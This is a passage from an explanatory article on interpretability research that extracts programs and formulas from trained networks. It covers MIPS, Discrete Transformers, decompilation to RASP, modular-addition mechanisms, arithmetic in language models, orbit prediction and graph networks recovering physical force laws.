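    return ys
```

The numbers arrive with the lowest bit first, so 3 is 1, 1, 0 and 1 is 1, 0, 0, followed by zeros. Adding them goes like this:

| Pass | Bit of 3 | Bit of 1 | Carry in | Output bit | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 0, 0, 1 with the lowest bit first, which is binary 100, or 4. This procedure is the ripple-carry adder, the binary version of the column addition children do on paper. The training data contained only sums and their answers, and neither the network nor MIPS started with a description of the procedure.

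### What MIPS could and couldn't extract

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, where solving a task meant producing a program that got everything in the test right. Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time (January 2024), which solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks and, by Michaud and colleagues' count, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, which leaves 19 that neither solved.

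The comparison was weak even for 2024. GPT-4 Turbo was given one input list of ten numbers and the matching output list, and had three tries at writing a program. The recurrent networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples, or at least 40 million examples in total. Ten numbers often fit more than one rule, and GPT-4 Turbo's results look partly like luck. It wrote correct programs for the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not of the last two or three, and for addition in base 6 but in no other base. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't show that MIPS beats a language model, since language models can write many programs far more complex than MIPS can produce. Current models are much better at code than GPT-4 Turbo, and would probably solve most of these tasks if given a fair number of examples.

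Many of the 32 successes are also similar. More than a third amount to remembering the last few numbers and then repeating one or adding them up. MIPS did extract more interesting programs, including running parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd) and simple simulations of Newton's laws. But although it extracted programs for addition in binary and modulo 3, it failed for addition in bases 3 to 7 and modulo 4 to 8.

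Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so all 30 failures were failures of extraction. They describe two main causes. Sometimes the hidden states nearly form a grid, but noise or curvature puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table. A person can still see the rule in the table, but the formula search needs an exact fit and finds nothing. This happened when the task was to compute the difference between two absolute values. In other cases the network doesn't use discrete states. When it has to output the most common number so far, it seems to keep the tally in a continuous quantity, so there are no clusters to find. The first problem looks fixable, and Michaud and colleagues report that many tasks failed only narrowly. The second is more serious because MIPS assumes that the network is a finite-state machine.

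Even when MIPS succeeds, the program can be harder to read than necessary. A programmer would write bitwise AND, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1, as `c and d`. MIPS produced two state variables and a formula with six clauses, most of which refer to bits from the previous step that don't affect the answer. The program is correct, but checking this takes some work.

A proof can settle such doubts. Michaud and colleagues translated the binary adder by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and added the statements the prover needed. Dafny then confirmed that the program always gives the same result as Dafny's own 10-bit addition. The proof covers only 10-bit inputs, although the paper describes it as a proof for any binary numbers. There are about a million pairs of such inputs, so a computer could have tried them all. The specification also ignores a carry out of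 the last bit, so 0 counts as the correct answer to 1,023 plus 1. The exercise does show that a program extracted from a network can be checked with the same verification tools as any other program, which no one could have done with the network's raw hidden states. Automating such proofs is a separate line of work.

### Training a transformer to become discrete

Transformers are harder to turn into readable programs. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, to which every layer adds its results. Features end up in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, so a single entry rarely corresponds to a single variable. One way to avoid this is to change the network before training it. In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen introduced Transformer Programs, which are transformers constrained so that their weights can be converted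 mechanically into a program. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) builds on that design with the Discrete Transformer, which works with ordinary numbers and is designed to produce short formulas.

Each component of a Discrete Transformer appends its result to a list as a new variable, so the results stay separate. Attention can only copy a number from one position to another. All arithmetic happens in small sub-networks, which normally take two variables and produce one. The final output is a weighted sum of the variables.

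Training works through small adjustments, which can't directly make an all-or-nothing choice such as which variable a component should read. Zhang and colleagues therefore let each component start by reading a blend of all the variables. During training, they lower a setting called the temperature from 10 to 0.1, which gradually narrows the blend to a single variable. The error falls first, and the choice of variables settles slightly later.

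The method then checks the recorded behaviour of each attention component to see whether it always copies from a fixed number of steps back, or copies the largest or smallest value within some window. Some components fit neither pattern, but on this benchmark they were noise or had no effect on the output. For the arithmetic, the method uses the symbolic regression program PySR to search for a formula that reproduces each sub-network's results. It works backwards from the output, substituting these rules and formulas until only the inputs remain.

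For example, one network learned whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. With $x$ for the current bit and $p$ for the previous one, the sub-network's formula was

$$v = 3.57\,(p-0.41)(x-0.41) - 0.61$$

and the output was $-0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p$. No one would recognise the rule in that. Multiplying it out gives $x + p - 2xp$, up to rounding, and now it's easy to check: two zeros give 0, a single one gives 1, and two ones give $1+1-2=0$.

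Zhang and colleagues compared the Discrete Transformer with MIPS on 24 tasks. The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20 of them, against 21 for MIPS. The Discrete Transformer got 99% on binary addition, which MIPS had solved, and neither method solved the other three: dividing a binary number by 3 (67% for the Discrete Transformer), checking whether parentheses balance (98%) and simulating motion in a magnetic field (2%). The selection favours the Discrete Transformer, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rule their formulas can't express, such as recognising palindromes. The new method is therefore no better than MIPS on the tasks MIPS was built for. But it also handles continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object or a damped oscillation, and it gave accurate programs for five tasks of this kind, which MIPS can't handle.

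The experiments in which Zhang and colleagues restricted the network are more surprising. A network trained to simulate a spring usually learned the rule

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t.$$

A network that normally learned the rule $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$ learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$ instead when researchers prevented it from reading the previous two outputs. The two rules are equivalent, since substituting $y_{t-2} - y_{t-3} + x_{t-1}$ for $y_{t-1}$ in the first gives the second. Another network normally computed the larger of two numbers by arithmetic, but switched to selecting it by attention when it had no arithmetic components. So the extracted program depends on the network's design as well as on the data. This is useful for a scientist who wants a law in a particular form, but it also means that finding a formula inside a network is weak evidence that nature "uses"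 that formula.

The restrictions make the networks much less flexible. A small Discrete Transformer failed to learn the parity of three bits with two inputs per sub-network, and needed three to learn it cleanly. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence grows. Networks with more components than necessary also produce longer programs. One oversized network produced a 78-line program for adding two numbers, which shrank to 22 lines after Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for complexity. The method also requires building the network to be readable from the start, so it can't be applied to one already trained in the usual way.

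### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, leave the network as it is. They start with small transformers of the same design as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, trained by standard methods. Their target is D-RASP, a version of RASP with four main operations:

- `select` gives every pair of positions a score for how relevant the second is to the first.
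- `aggregate` uses those scores to average a variable over the current position and all earlier ones.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

The first stage is an exact translation. At the input, a transformer represents each position as the sum of two vectors, $E\,t$ for the symbol there (its token) and $P\,p$ for its place in the sequence. Attention scores a pair of positions $i$ and $j$ by

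$$(E\,t_i + P\,p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E\,t_j + P\,p_j)$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are learned matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with place, place with symbol, and place with place. Each term becomes one `select` line. A person can read its matrix directly, because the rows and columns now stand for actual symbols or places and no longer for arbitrary directions inside the network. The same trick works in later layers, as long as the program has a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network.

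Transformers regularly rescale their internal numbers by dividing them by their spread, a step called layer normalization. The spread depends on all the numbers at once, so this step prevents the sum from splitting into separate terms. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed constant can replace the division with almost no effect on the output. Under this assumption, they prove that every such transformer has an exactly equivalent D-RASP program. The assumption doesn't hold for every network, so they have to test it for each one.

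The exact program is usually far too long to read. In a transformer with four attention heads per layer (a head is one attention unit), each variable can pass through one of the heads or skip them all, and can then pass through the per-position function or skip it. This multiplies the number of variables by ten at every layer, from 2 at the input to 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables that reaches it. The full program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network.

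The second stage therefore removes the parts that aren't needed. Each connection gets a gate that can replace its signal with a constant, and a training procedure closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. It starts with whole components, then moves to individual routes, so the computer never has to write out all 16 million lines. Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with entries from a small library, such as "the same symbol" or "one position earlier".

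Both the 56-line and the 16-million-line program came from networks that had learned to find the most frequent letter in a string. After pruning, both came down to the same three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)              # share of each letter so far
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))   # score each letter by its share
prediction = softmax(logits1)              # favour the highest score
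```

The first line has no `select` scores, so it takes a plain average, which gives the share of each letter. The rest picks the letter with the largest share.

The program for copying a list of different numbers is more interesting. Given a start marker, 14, 23, 6 and a separator, the network has to output 14, 23, 6 and an end marker. In simplified form, its program works as follows:

| Line | What it does | In the example |
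| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Each position selects the position just before it | 23 selects 14 |
| 2 | Each position stores the symbol found there in `a1` | The position of 23 stores 14 |
| 3 | The current position selects earlier positions whose `a1` equals the current symbol | After writing 14, select the position that stores 14 |
| 4 | The program reads the symbol at the selected position into `a2` | That symbol is 23 |
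| 5 | `a2` becomes the score for the next symbol | 23 gets a high score |
| 6 | A constant slightly favours the end marker | It has no effect yet |
| 7 | The highest score wins | The output is 23 |

The program looks up what followed the current number the last time it appeared and writes that down. A special rule at the separator produces the first number. After the 6, the only match is the separator, so no number gets a high score and the constant in line 6 ends the copying. The method found this mechanism automatically; researchers had already found it by hand in language models, where they call it an induction head.

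The program also shows where the network should fail. If the list were 14, 23, 14, 6, two different numbers would follow 14, and line 3 would select both. When numbers could repeat in the training lists but pairs of neighbouring numbers could not, networks learned to match on the last two numbers instead of one. With unrestricted repetition, no fixed number of preceding symbols is always enough to identify the next one, and the network that Huang and colleagues trained on such lists didn't learn to copy long ones.

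Another program checks brackets nested at most four deep. The check depends on how many brackets are open, but averaging gives only shares, not counts. The start marker occurs exactly once, so the program uses its share as the unit. It allows another opening bracket only while the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the start marker's share.

### How close the match is

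Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same output as the network on at least 90% of inputs, at every position that counts. This is a direct measure of faithfulness, but it is a lower bar than the one MIPS had to clear:

| Method | Network | What counts as success | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIPS | The smallest recurrent network that does the task | The program gets the whole test right | 32 of 62 tasks |
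| Discrete Transformer | A transformer designed to become discrete | The program has 100% accuracy | 20 of the 24 tasks compared with MIPS |
| D-RASP | An ordinary small transformer | The program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs | 17 of 28 tasks |

Replacing a network with the program extracted from it can reduce accuracy. The transformer that sorts lists got 98% to 100% of them right, depending on their length, while the final program extracted from it got 90%. In two other cases, the last simplification lowered the match to 86% and 80%, below the threshold. But the program for the most frequent letter scored 100%, because replacing a slightly irregular matrix with a clean one removed the network's small errors.

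People also still have to interpret parts of many of the programs. The library covered only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the per-position functions. For the rest, people have to work out what each one does from a plot of its matrix or of sample inputs and outputs. In the sorting program, for example, the plot shows that the largest weight for each number is on the next larger one. That is enough to understand the network, and a programmer who understands it can easily write a correct sorting program. But sorting and the other algorithms that these three methods recovered were already known. Michaud and colleagues suggest that MIPS could one day discover entirely new algorithms, but it hasn't done so yet.

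The choice of network matters too. MIPS reduced running parity to a single operation, `a ^ b`, because a recurrent network can carry one bit along and flip it at each 1. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer to judge the parity of a whole string. It got 94% right on short strings and 63% on long ones, and they couldn't decompile it. The tasks also differed, since the recurrent network had to give an answer after every bit. Still, it seems that even a task with a very short program can be a poor candidate for extraction if that program doesn't suit the network.

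### Networks that generalize are easier to decompile

Researchers had previously conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones (length generalization) if a short RASP program can solve the task. The conjecture does not imply that the trained network contains such a program. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of length up to 50 and evaluated them on lengths up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on long inputs.

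Of 11 algorithmic tasks, eight had a network that still worked on long inputs, and decompilation succeeded for all eight. It failed for the other three, which were parity, addition and copying with repetition. The experiments also covered 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "no three zeros in a row". Networks generalized on 14 of these languages, and decompilation succeeded for nine of the 14. It failed for the three networks that didn't generalize. It also failed for five that worked perfectly on long inputs, because a constant couldn't replace their layer normalization.

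The split on the algorithmic tasks is less clean when more networks are trained. Huang and colleagues trained ten copies of one network for each of the eight tasks, varying only the random starting weights. Generalization and decompilability were still strongly linked, but a network could have one without the other. On copying with unique pairs, all ten networks generalized but only seven could be decompiled. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, none passed the 90% mark on long inputs, but two could be decompiled. Where extraction worked, the programs were fairly consistent across copies. All ten networks for finding the most frequent letter gave the same program, though the seven decompiled networks for copying with unique pairs gave four different ones.

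Part of the link also has a less interesting explanation. The program has to match the network on inputs of every length up to 150, so if the network breaks down on long inputs, the program must reproduce its mistakes. There is no reason to expect erratic mistakes to have a short description. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on the longest ones. When they required a match only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable. The other three did not, and replacing their layer normalization still destroyed nearly all of the match. These three networks answered at least 99.4% of short inputs correctly, but the method could not reduce their computation to a short program.

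## Whether networks learn general rules or collections of shortcuts

When extraction fails, as it did for the three transformers that were nearly perfect on short inputs, the network may be using a collection of shortcuts that has no short description, or it may contain a short rule that the method missed. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by choosing tasks with a known short rule and looking inside trained networks for that rule or an equivalent one.

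### A network that adds by rotation

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training.

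The network first memorized the pairs it was trained on and did badly on all the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. Memorizing the training pairs wouldn't give the network the answers to new ones, so it must have learned some kind of rule, which Nanda and colleagues identified.

The network places every number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. To add $a$ and $b$ it adds their angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\phi = w_k b$, using the identity

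$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52,$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are constants, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 113. If every $\alpha_k$ is 1 for simplicity, then at $c = 7$ all five cosines equal 1 and the score is 5. At $c = 8$, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a score of −1.97. Combining several faster circles makes the correct answer stand out more than a single circle with $k=1$ would, because that circle would give 8 a score of 0.998, so close to the correct answer's 1 that a little noise could reverse their order.

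The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. This fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or replace part of a network to see whether it performs worse. Before the ablations, the network's loss was about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

| Change | Effect on the loss |
| --- | --- |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | Rises significantly |
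| Remove everything except those frequencies | Falls by 70% |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas | Rises by 3%, with no effect on accuracy |
| Remove the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the five cosines and sines | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

I find the second row the most convincing.

 
The idealized formula does the job better than the network does, so whatever else the network contains is mostly noise or leftover memorization.

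During training, the circles formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved, and the memorized answers faded after that. Weight decay, a setting that constantly shrinks the weights, probably caused the rule to displace the table, because the rule needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked, so two networks with the same design and training data can differ in whether they contain a rule to extract. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats the network as containing a generalizing circuit and a memorizing one.

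Even this rule is longer than the shortest program for the task, `(a + b) % 113`. A faithful translation of the weights would be full of sines and cosines, and someone would still have to notice that they compute modular addition.

### One task, several methods

Tegmark's group soon found an alternative to the rotation method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. The networks with ordinary attention appeared to add angles, which the paper calls the Clock method. This requires multiplying cosines and sines, which attention makes easy. The networks with fixed attention used the Pizza method, which needs only averages and absolute values.

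The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, this is what happens to four pairs that all add up to 6 modulo 12:

| Pair | Where the halfway point lies | Distance from the centre (edge = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 4 | Towards 3 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | Towards 3 | 0.5 |
| 7 and 11 | Towards 9 | 0.5 |
| 12 and 6 | At the centre | 0 |

All four points are on the line from 3 to 9. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the point is nearest to, much like finding a slice of pizza. But the centre is on every line, so the method can't handle numbers directly opposite each other. This weakness shows up in the scores:

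$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the distance in the table. Networks avoid the problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one fixed-attention network, one circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, three circles for 91.4% and all six for 100%. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

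Most of the transformers that learned the task perfectly were less tidy than these. Only 34% of those with one layer, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves explaining their methods to future work.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They downloaded one network of each design that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and trained hundreds more themselves. In both designs, the signals entering the first layer of neurons formed the same disc, the shape produced by adding the two points on the circle. They conclude that both designs use the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise naturally.

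The disc is good evidence that both kinds of network begin the computation in the same way. Whether they use the same algorithm overall is less clear, because Zhong and colleagues also found that the final scores depended strongly on $a-b$ in one network and much less in the other. The theorem by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also assumes that each neuron responds to a simple sum of two waves, so it doesn't establish what the networks without circles are doing. Still, trigonometry seems to be a common solution. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a network that produces its answers as images.

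This matters little if the goal is to replace the network, since all these networks give the right answers. It matters more to a scientist who hopes to learn about the task itself, because extraction recovers one network's method and other networks may use different ones. Similarly, restricting the network in the simulated spring example changed the formula.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, and two studies reached seemingly opposite conclusions about what the models learn. Both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two open models with between six and seven billion parameters, so the disagreement isn't simply due to the choice of models.

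Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a structured method. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The models' internal representation of a number $a$ was close to a combination of nine quantities: $a$ itself, plus

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \text{ and } \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

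The circle with $T=10$ represents the last digit, and the circle with $T=2$ represents whether the number is even. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so the paper calls the structure a generalized helix.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on one sum, replaced its internal state for the first number with the state from a different sum, and measured how much the score of the second sum's answer rose. At the most responsive layer, copying the full state raised the score by 8.34. Using the nine-number helix instead raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. A few attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

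The evidence is strong for the helix but weaker for trigonometry. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and only hypothesize that it uses trigonometric identities. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons and found what it calls a "bag of heuristics". It covered all four arithmetic operations in four models, mainly Llama3-8B, where about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the model's arithmetic performance. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron responds to 226 − 68 because the result is between 150 and 180. Many small increases like this add up to give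 158 the highest score, without any single neuron having to compute the answer.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems the pattern applied to, and by less on other problems. The 91% comes from a somewhat lenient test, since the researchers drew up the list of patterns after looking at the neurons and counted a 60% overlap as a match.

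The two accounts may be compatible. The bag of heuristics may partly be the helix seen one neuron at a time. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle with $T=2$, and one that responds to a range of results could be reading the straight line or the slow circle with $T=100$. Kantamneni and Tegmark's work supports this, since they modelled GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of helix waves and kept about 75% of the performance. But Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock could be one method among several.

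Whichever description is better, these models don't carry out a clean algorithm. GPT-J gets about one in five two-digit sums wrong, whereas adding angles correctly would always give the right answer. A program meant to represent GPT-J's arithmetic faithfully would have to reproduce those mistakes, even though one that added perfectly would be more useful. Researchers can't find out how a model adds just by asking it, because its stated method can differ from the one it uses. These models are also all far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do arithmetic differently.

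### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler's ellipses describe how planets move, and Newton's law of gravitation explains why and also applies to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them. (A foundation model is a network trained on a broad prediction task so that people can adapt it to others.) They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with a squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that the planet stays where it is.

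They then trained the network further to output the force on a planet, using 9,000 simulated systems and two moments from each of 1,000 test systems. If it already represented something like Newton's law, it should have learned this easily and applied it correctly to the rest of the test data. Finally, they used PySR to search for a formula connecting its predicted forces to the two masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the distance $r$. The correct formula is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas:

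| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of them don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues also applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The procedure recovered Newton's law all five times, so PySR did not cause the failure.

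That predictor had an unfair advantage, however. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could learn about the mass only from the two sample forces. A second experiment largely avoided this problem by using pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, so that both moved noticeably. The resulting force law was still wrong: $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

A more basic limitation is that PySR didn't use the network's weights. It fitted equations to the network's answers on a new task after further training. The experiment therefore shows that the network couldn't readily use Newton's law, but it doesn't rule out that the network had encoded something like the law.

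*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how the original network received coordinates. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, the network's internal map of space was poor, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

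They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. They then measured how accurately a linear formula could read various quantities from the networks' internal states, where 1 is a perfect fit:

| Positions the network could see | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
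| Last 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| Last 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done, when it is given a long history of positions, but it computes something much closer to Newton's force when it is given only two. This is a substantial reply to Vafa and colleagues, since it shows that a fairly ordinary transformer can represent the force. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more, and they also knew which quantities to look for, as they acknowledge. They didn't extract a formula. The networks with the longer history also made better predictions, so someone who judged networks only by accuracy would have chosen one that seems to fit ellipses.

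### When there is a short rule to find

A network is most likely to learn a compact rule when the rule suits its design and the alternatives do worse on the training objective. In modular addition, weight decay penalized a memorized table more heavily than rotation. In the orbit experiments, an ellipse was enough for accurate predictions, so training did not push the network to learn about forces until the experimenters took away most of its history. Language models get much of the benefit of correct arithmetic from approximate patterns, and arithmetic is a small part of what they learn. Good performance far outside the training data is a useful sign of a compact rule, and transformers that handle longer inputs than those in training can usually be decompiled. But the network may have learned a different compact rule from the one researchers have in mind. A search for Newton's law, for example,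 would miss the ellipse.

Sometimes a network's algorithm looks messy because of how researchers analyzed it. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number $p$, and earlier researchers found that they seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the earlier analyses, which split the network's signals into waves that suit addition. Splitting them into waves that suit multiplication shows that only a few frequencies matter and that the network again uses rotation.

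The network turns multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, so the network can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents to get $3^5$. This equals 5 modulo 7, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network had learned a short rule, but finding it required knowing this piece of number theory.

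A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence about the network unless other evidence rules out a fault in the method. If the network makes mistakes that a rule would avoid, as GPT-J does with addition, it isn't following that rule reliably, and a better method won't change this. If the network works perfectly on inputs beyond its training data and extraction still fails, as happened with five of the formal languages, the method is more likely at fault. Researchers can also test the method on a transformer compiled from a known program. These checks are much harder to apply when nobody knows the rule, which is when extraction would be most valuable.

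## Extracting findings from networks trained on real scientific data

A formula can match a network perfectly and still be wrong about the world, because the network itself may be wrong. When nobody knows the answer in advance, someone has to check the formula against evidence from outside the network, such as later observations, a laboratory experiment or a new group of patients. The clearest early examples come from physics, where researchers could build much of the answer's structure into the network before training it.

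### Messages that turn into forces

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, developed their method on simulated particles. They used a graph network, which treats a system as a set of objects with links between them. It contains two small ordinary networks. The first, $\phi^e$, takes a pair of objects and outputs a list of numbers, the message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each object, and the second small network, $\phi^v$, turns the total into a prediction:

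$$\text{acceleration of } i = \phi^v\Big(v_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} \phi^e(v_i, v_j)\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ lists the mass, charge and position of object $i$. Physicists calculate motion in much the same way, by adding up the forces on an object and dividing by its mass. But if each message has 100 numbers, the network can encode a force in countless ways, leaving a formula search with no simple quantity to fit.

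Cranmer and colleagues therefore made the messages small. One way was to limit each message to as many numbers as a force has components, which is two in two dimensions and three in three dimensions. Another was to keep all 100 numbers but add their size to the loss, so that training pushes the unnecessary ones towards zero.

The reason this works is fairly simple. Leave mass aside, and suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. With one neighbour, $\phi^v$ has to turn the message $e_1$ into the force $f_1$. With two, it has to turn $e_1 + e_2$ into $f_1 + f_2$. So

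$$\phi^v(e_1 + e_2) = \phi^v(e_1) + \phi^v(e_2),$$

which makes $\phi^v$ linear. If the message is also no longer than the force, we can invert $\phi^v$, and the message must be the force itself, apart from a rotation or a stretch.

After training, Cranmer and colleagues recorded the messages for thousands of pairs and ran symbolic regression on the number that varied most. For gravity in three dimensions, one network gave

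$$\frac{0.021\,m_2\Delta x - 0.077\,m_2\Delta y}{r^3},$$

which is an inverse-square force seen from a tilted angle. The receiving object's own mass is missing, as it should be, because it cancels out of the acceleration.

They simulated six kinds of force, each in two and three dimensions. The table covers four of them: electric charges, springs, and two gravity-like forces, which weaken with the distance or with its square. The fit measures how well the true forces account for the messages, with 1 as a perfect score:

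| Message | Fit to the true forces | Laws recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 numbers, unrestricted | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| As long as the force | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on size | 0.98 to 1.00, but below 0.01 for electric charges | 6 of 8 |
| 100 noisy numbers, penalty on information | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 of 8 |

The unrestricted networks predicted accelerations about as well as the networks with the shortest messages, so one could not tell from accuracy alone that only one of the two designs contained a readable force law.

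The network also makes the search much smaller. If finding each of two functions means testing a billion candidate formulas, finding both at once means testing $10^{18}$ pairs, but finding them separately takes two billion tests. When Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa the raw particle data without a network, it produced only meaningless formulas that fit badly.

### A formula for dark matter

They then tried a problem whose answer they didn't know. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours. The data were 215,854 halos from one simulation of the universe. With the penalty on size, only one of the 100 numbers in each message varied noticeably, so the formula search had a single quantity to explain. It produced

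$$\text{excess density} = a + \frac{S}{b + cM}, \qquad S = \sum_{\text{neighbours } n}\frac{M_n + d}{(g\,r_n)^{k} + f}$$

where $M$ is the halo's own mass, $M_n$ is a neighbour's mass, $r_n$ is the distance to that neighbour, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.0882, against 0.121 for a hand-made formula and 0.421 for always guessing the same value.

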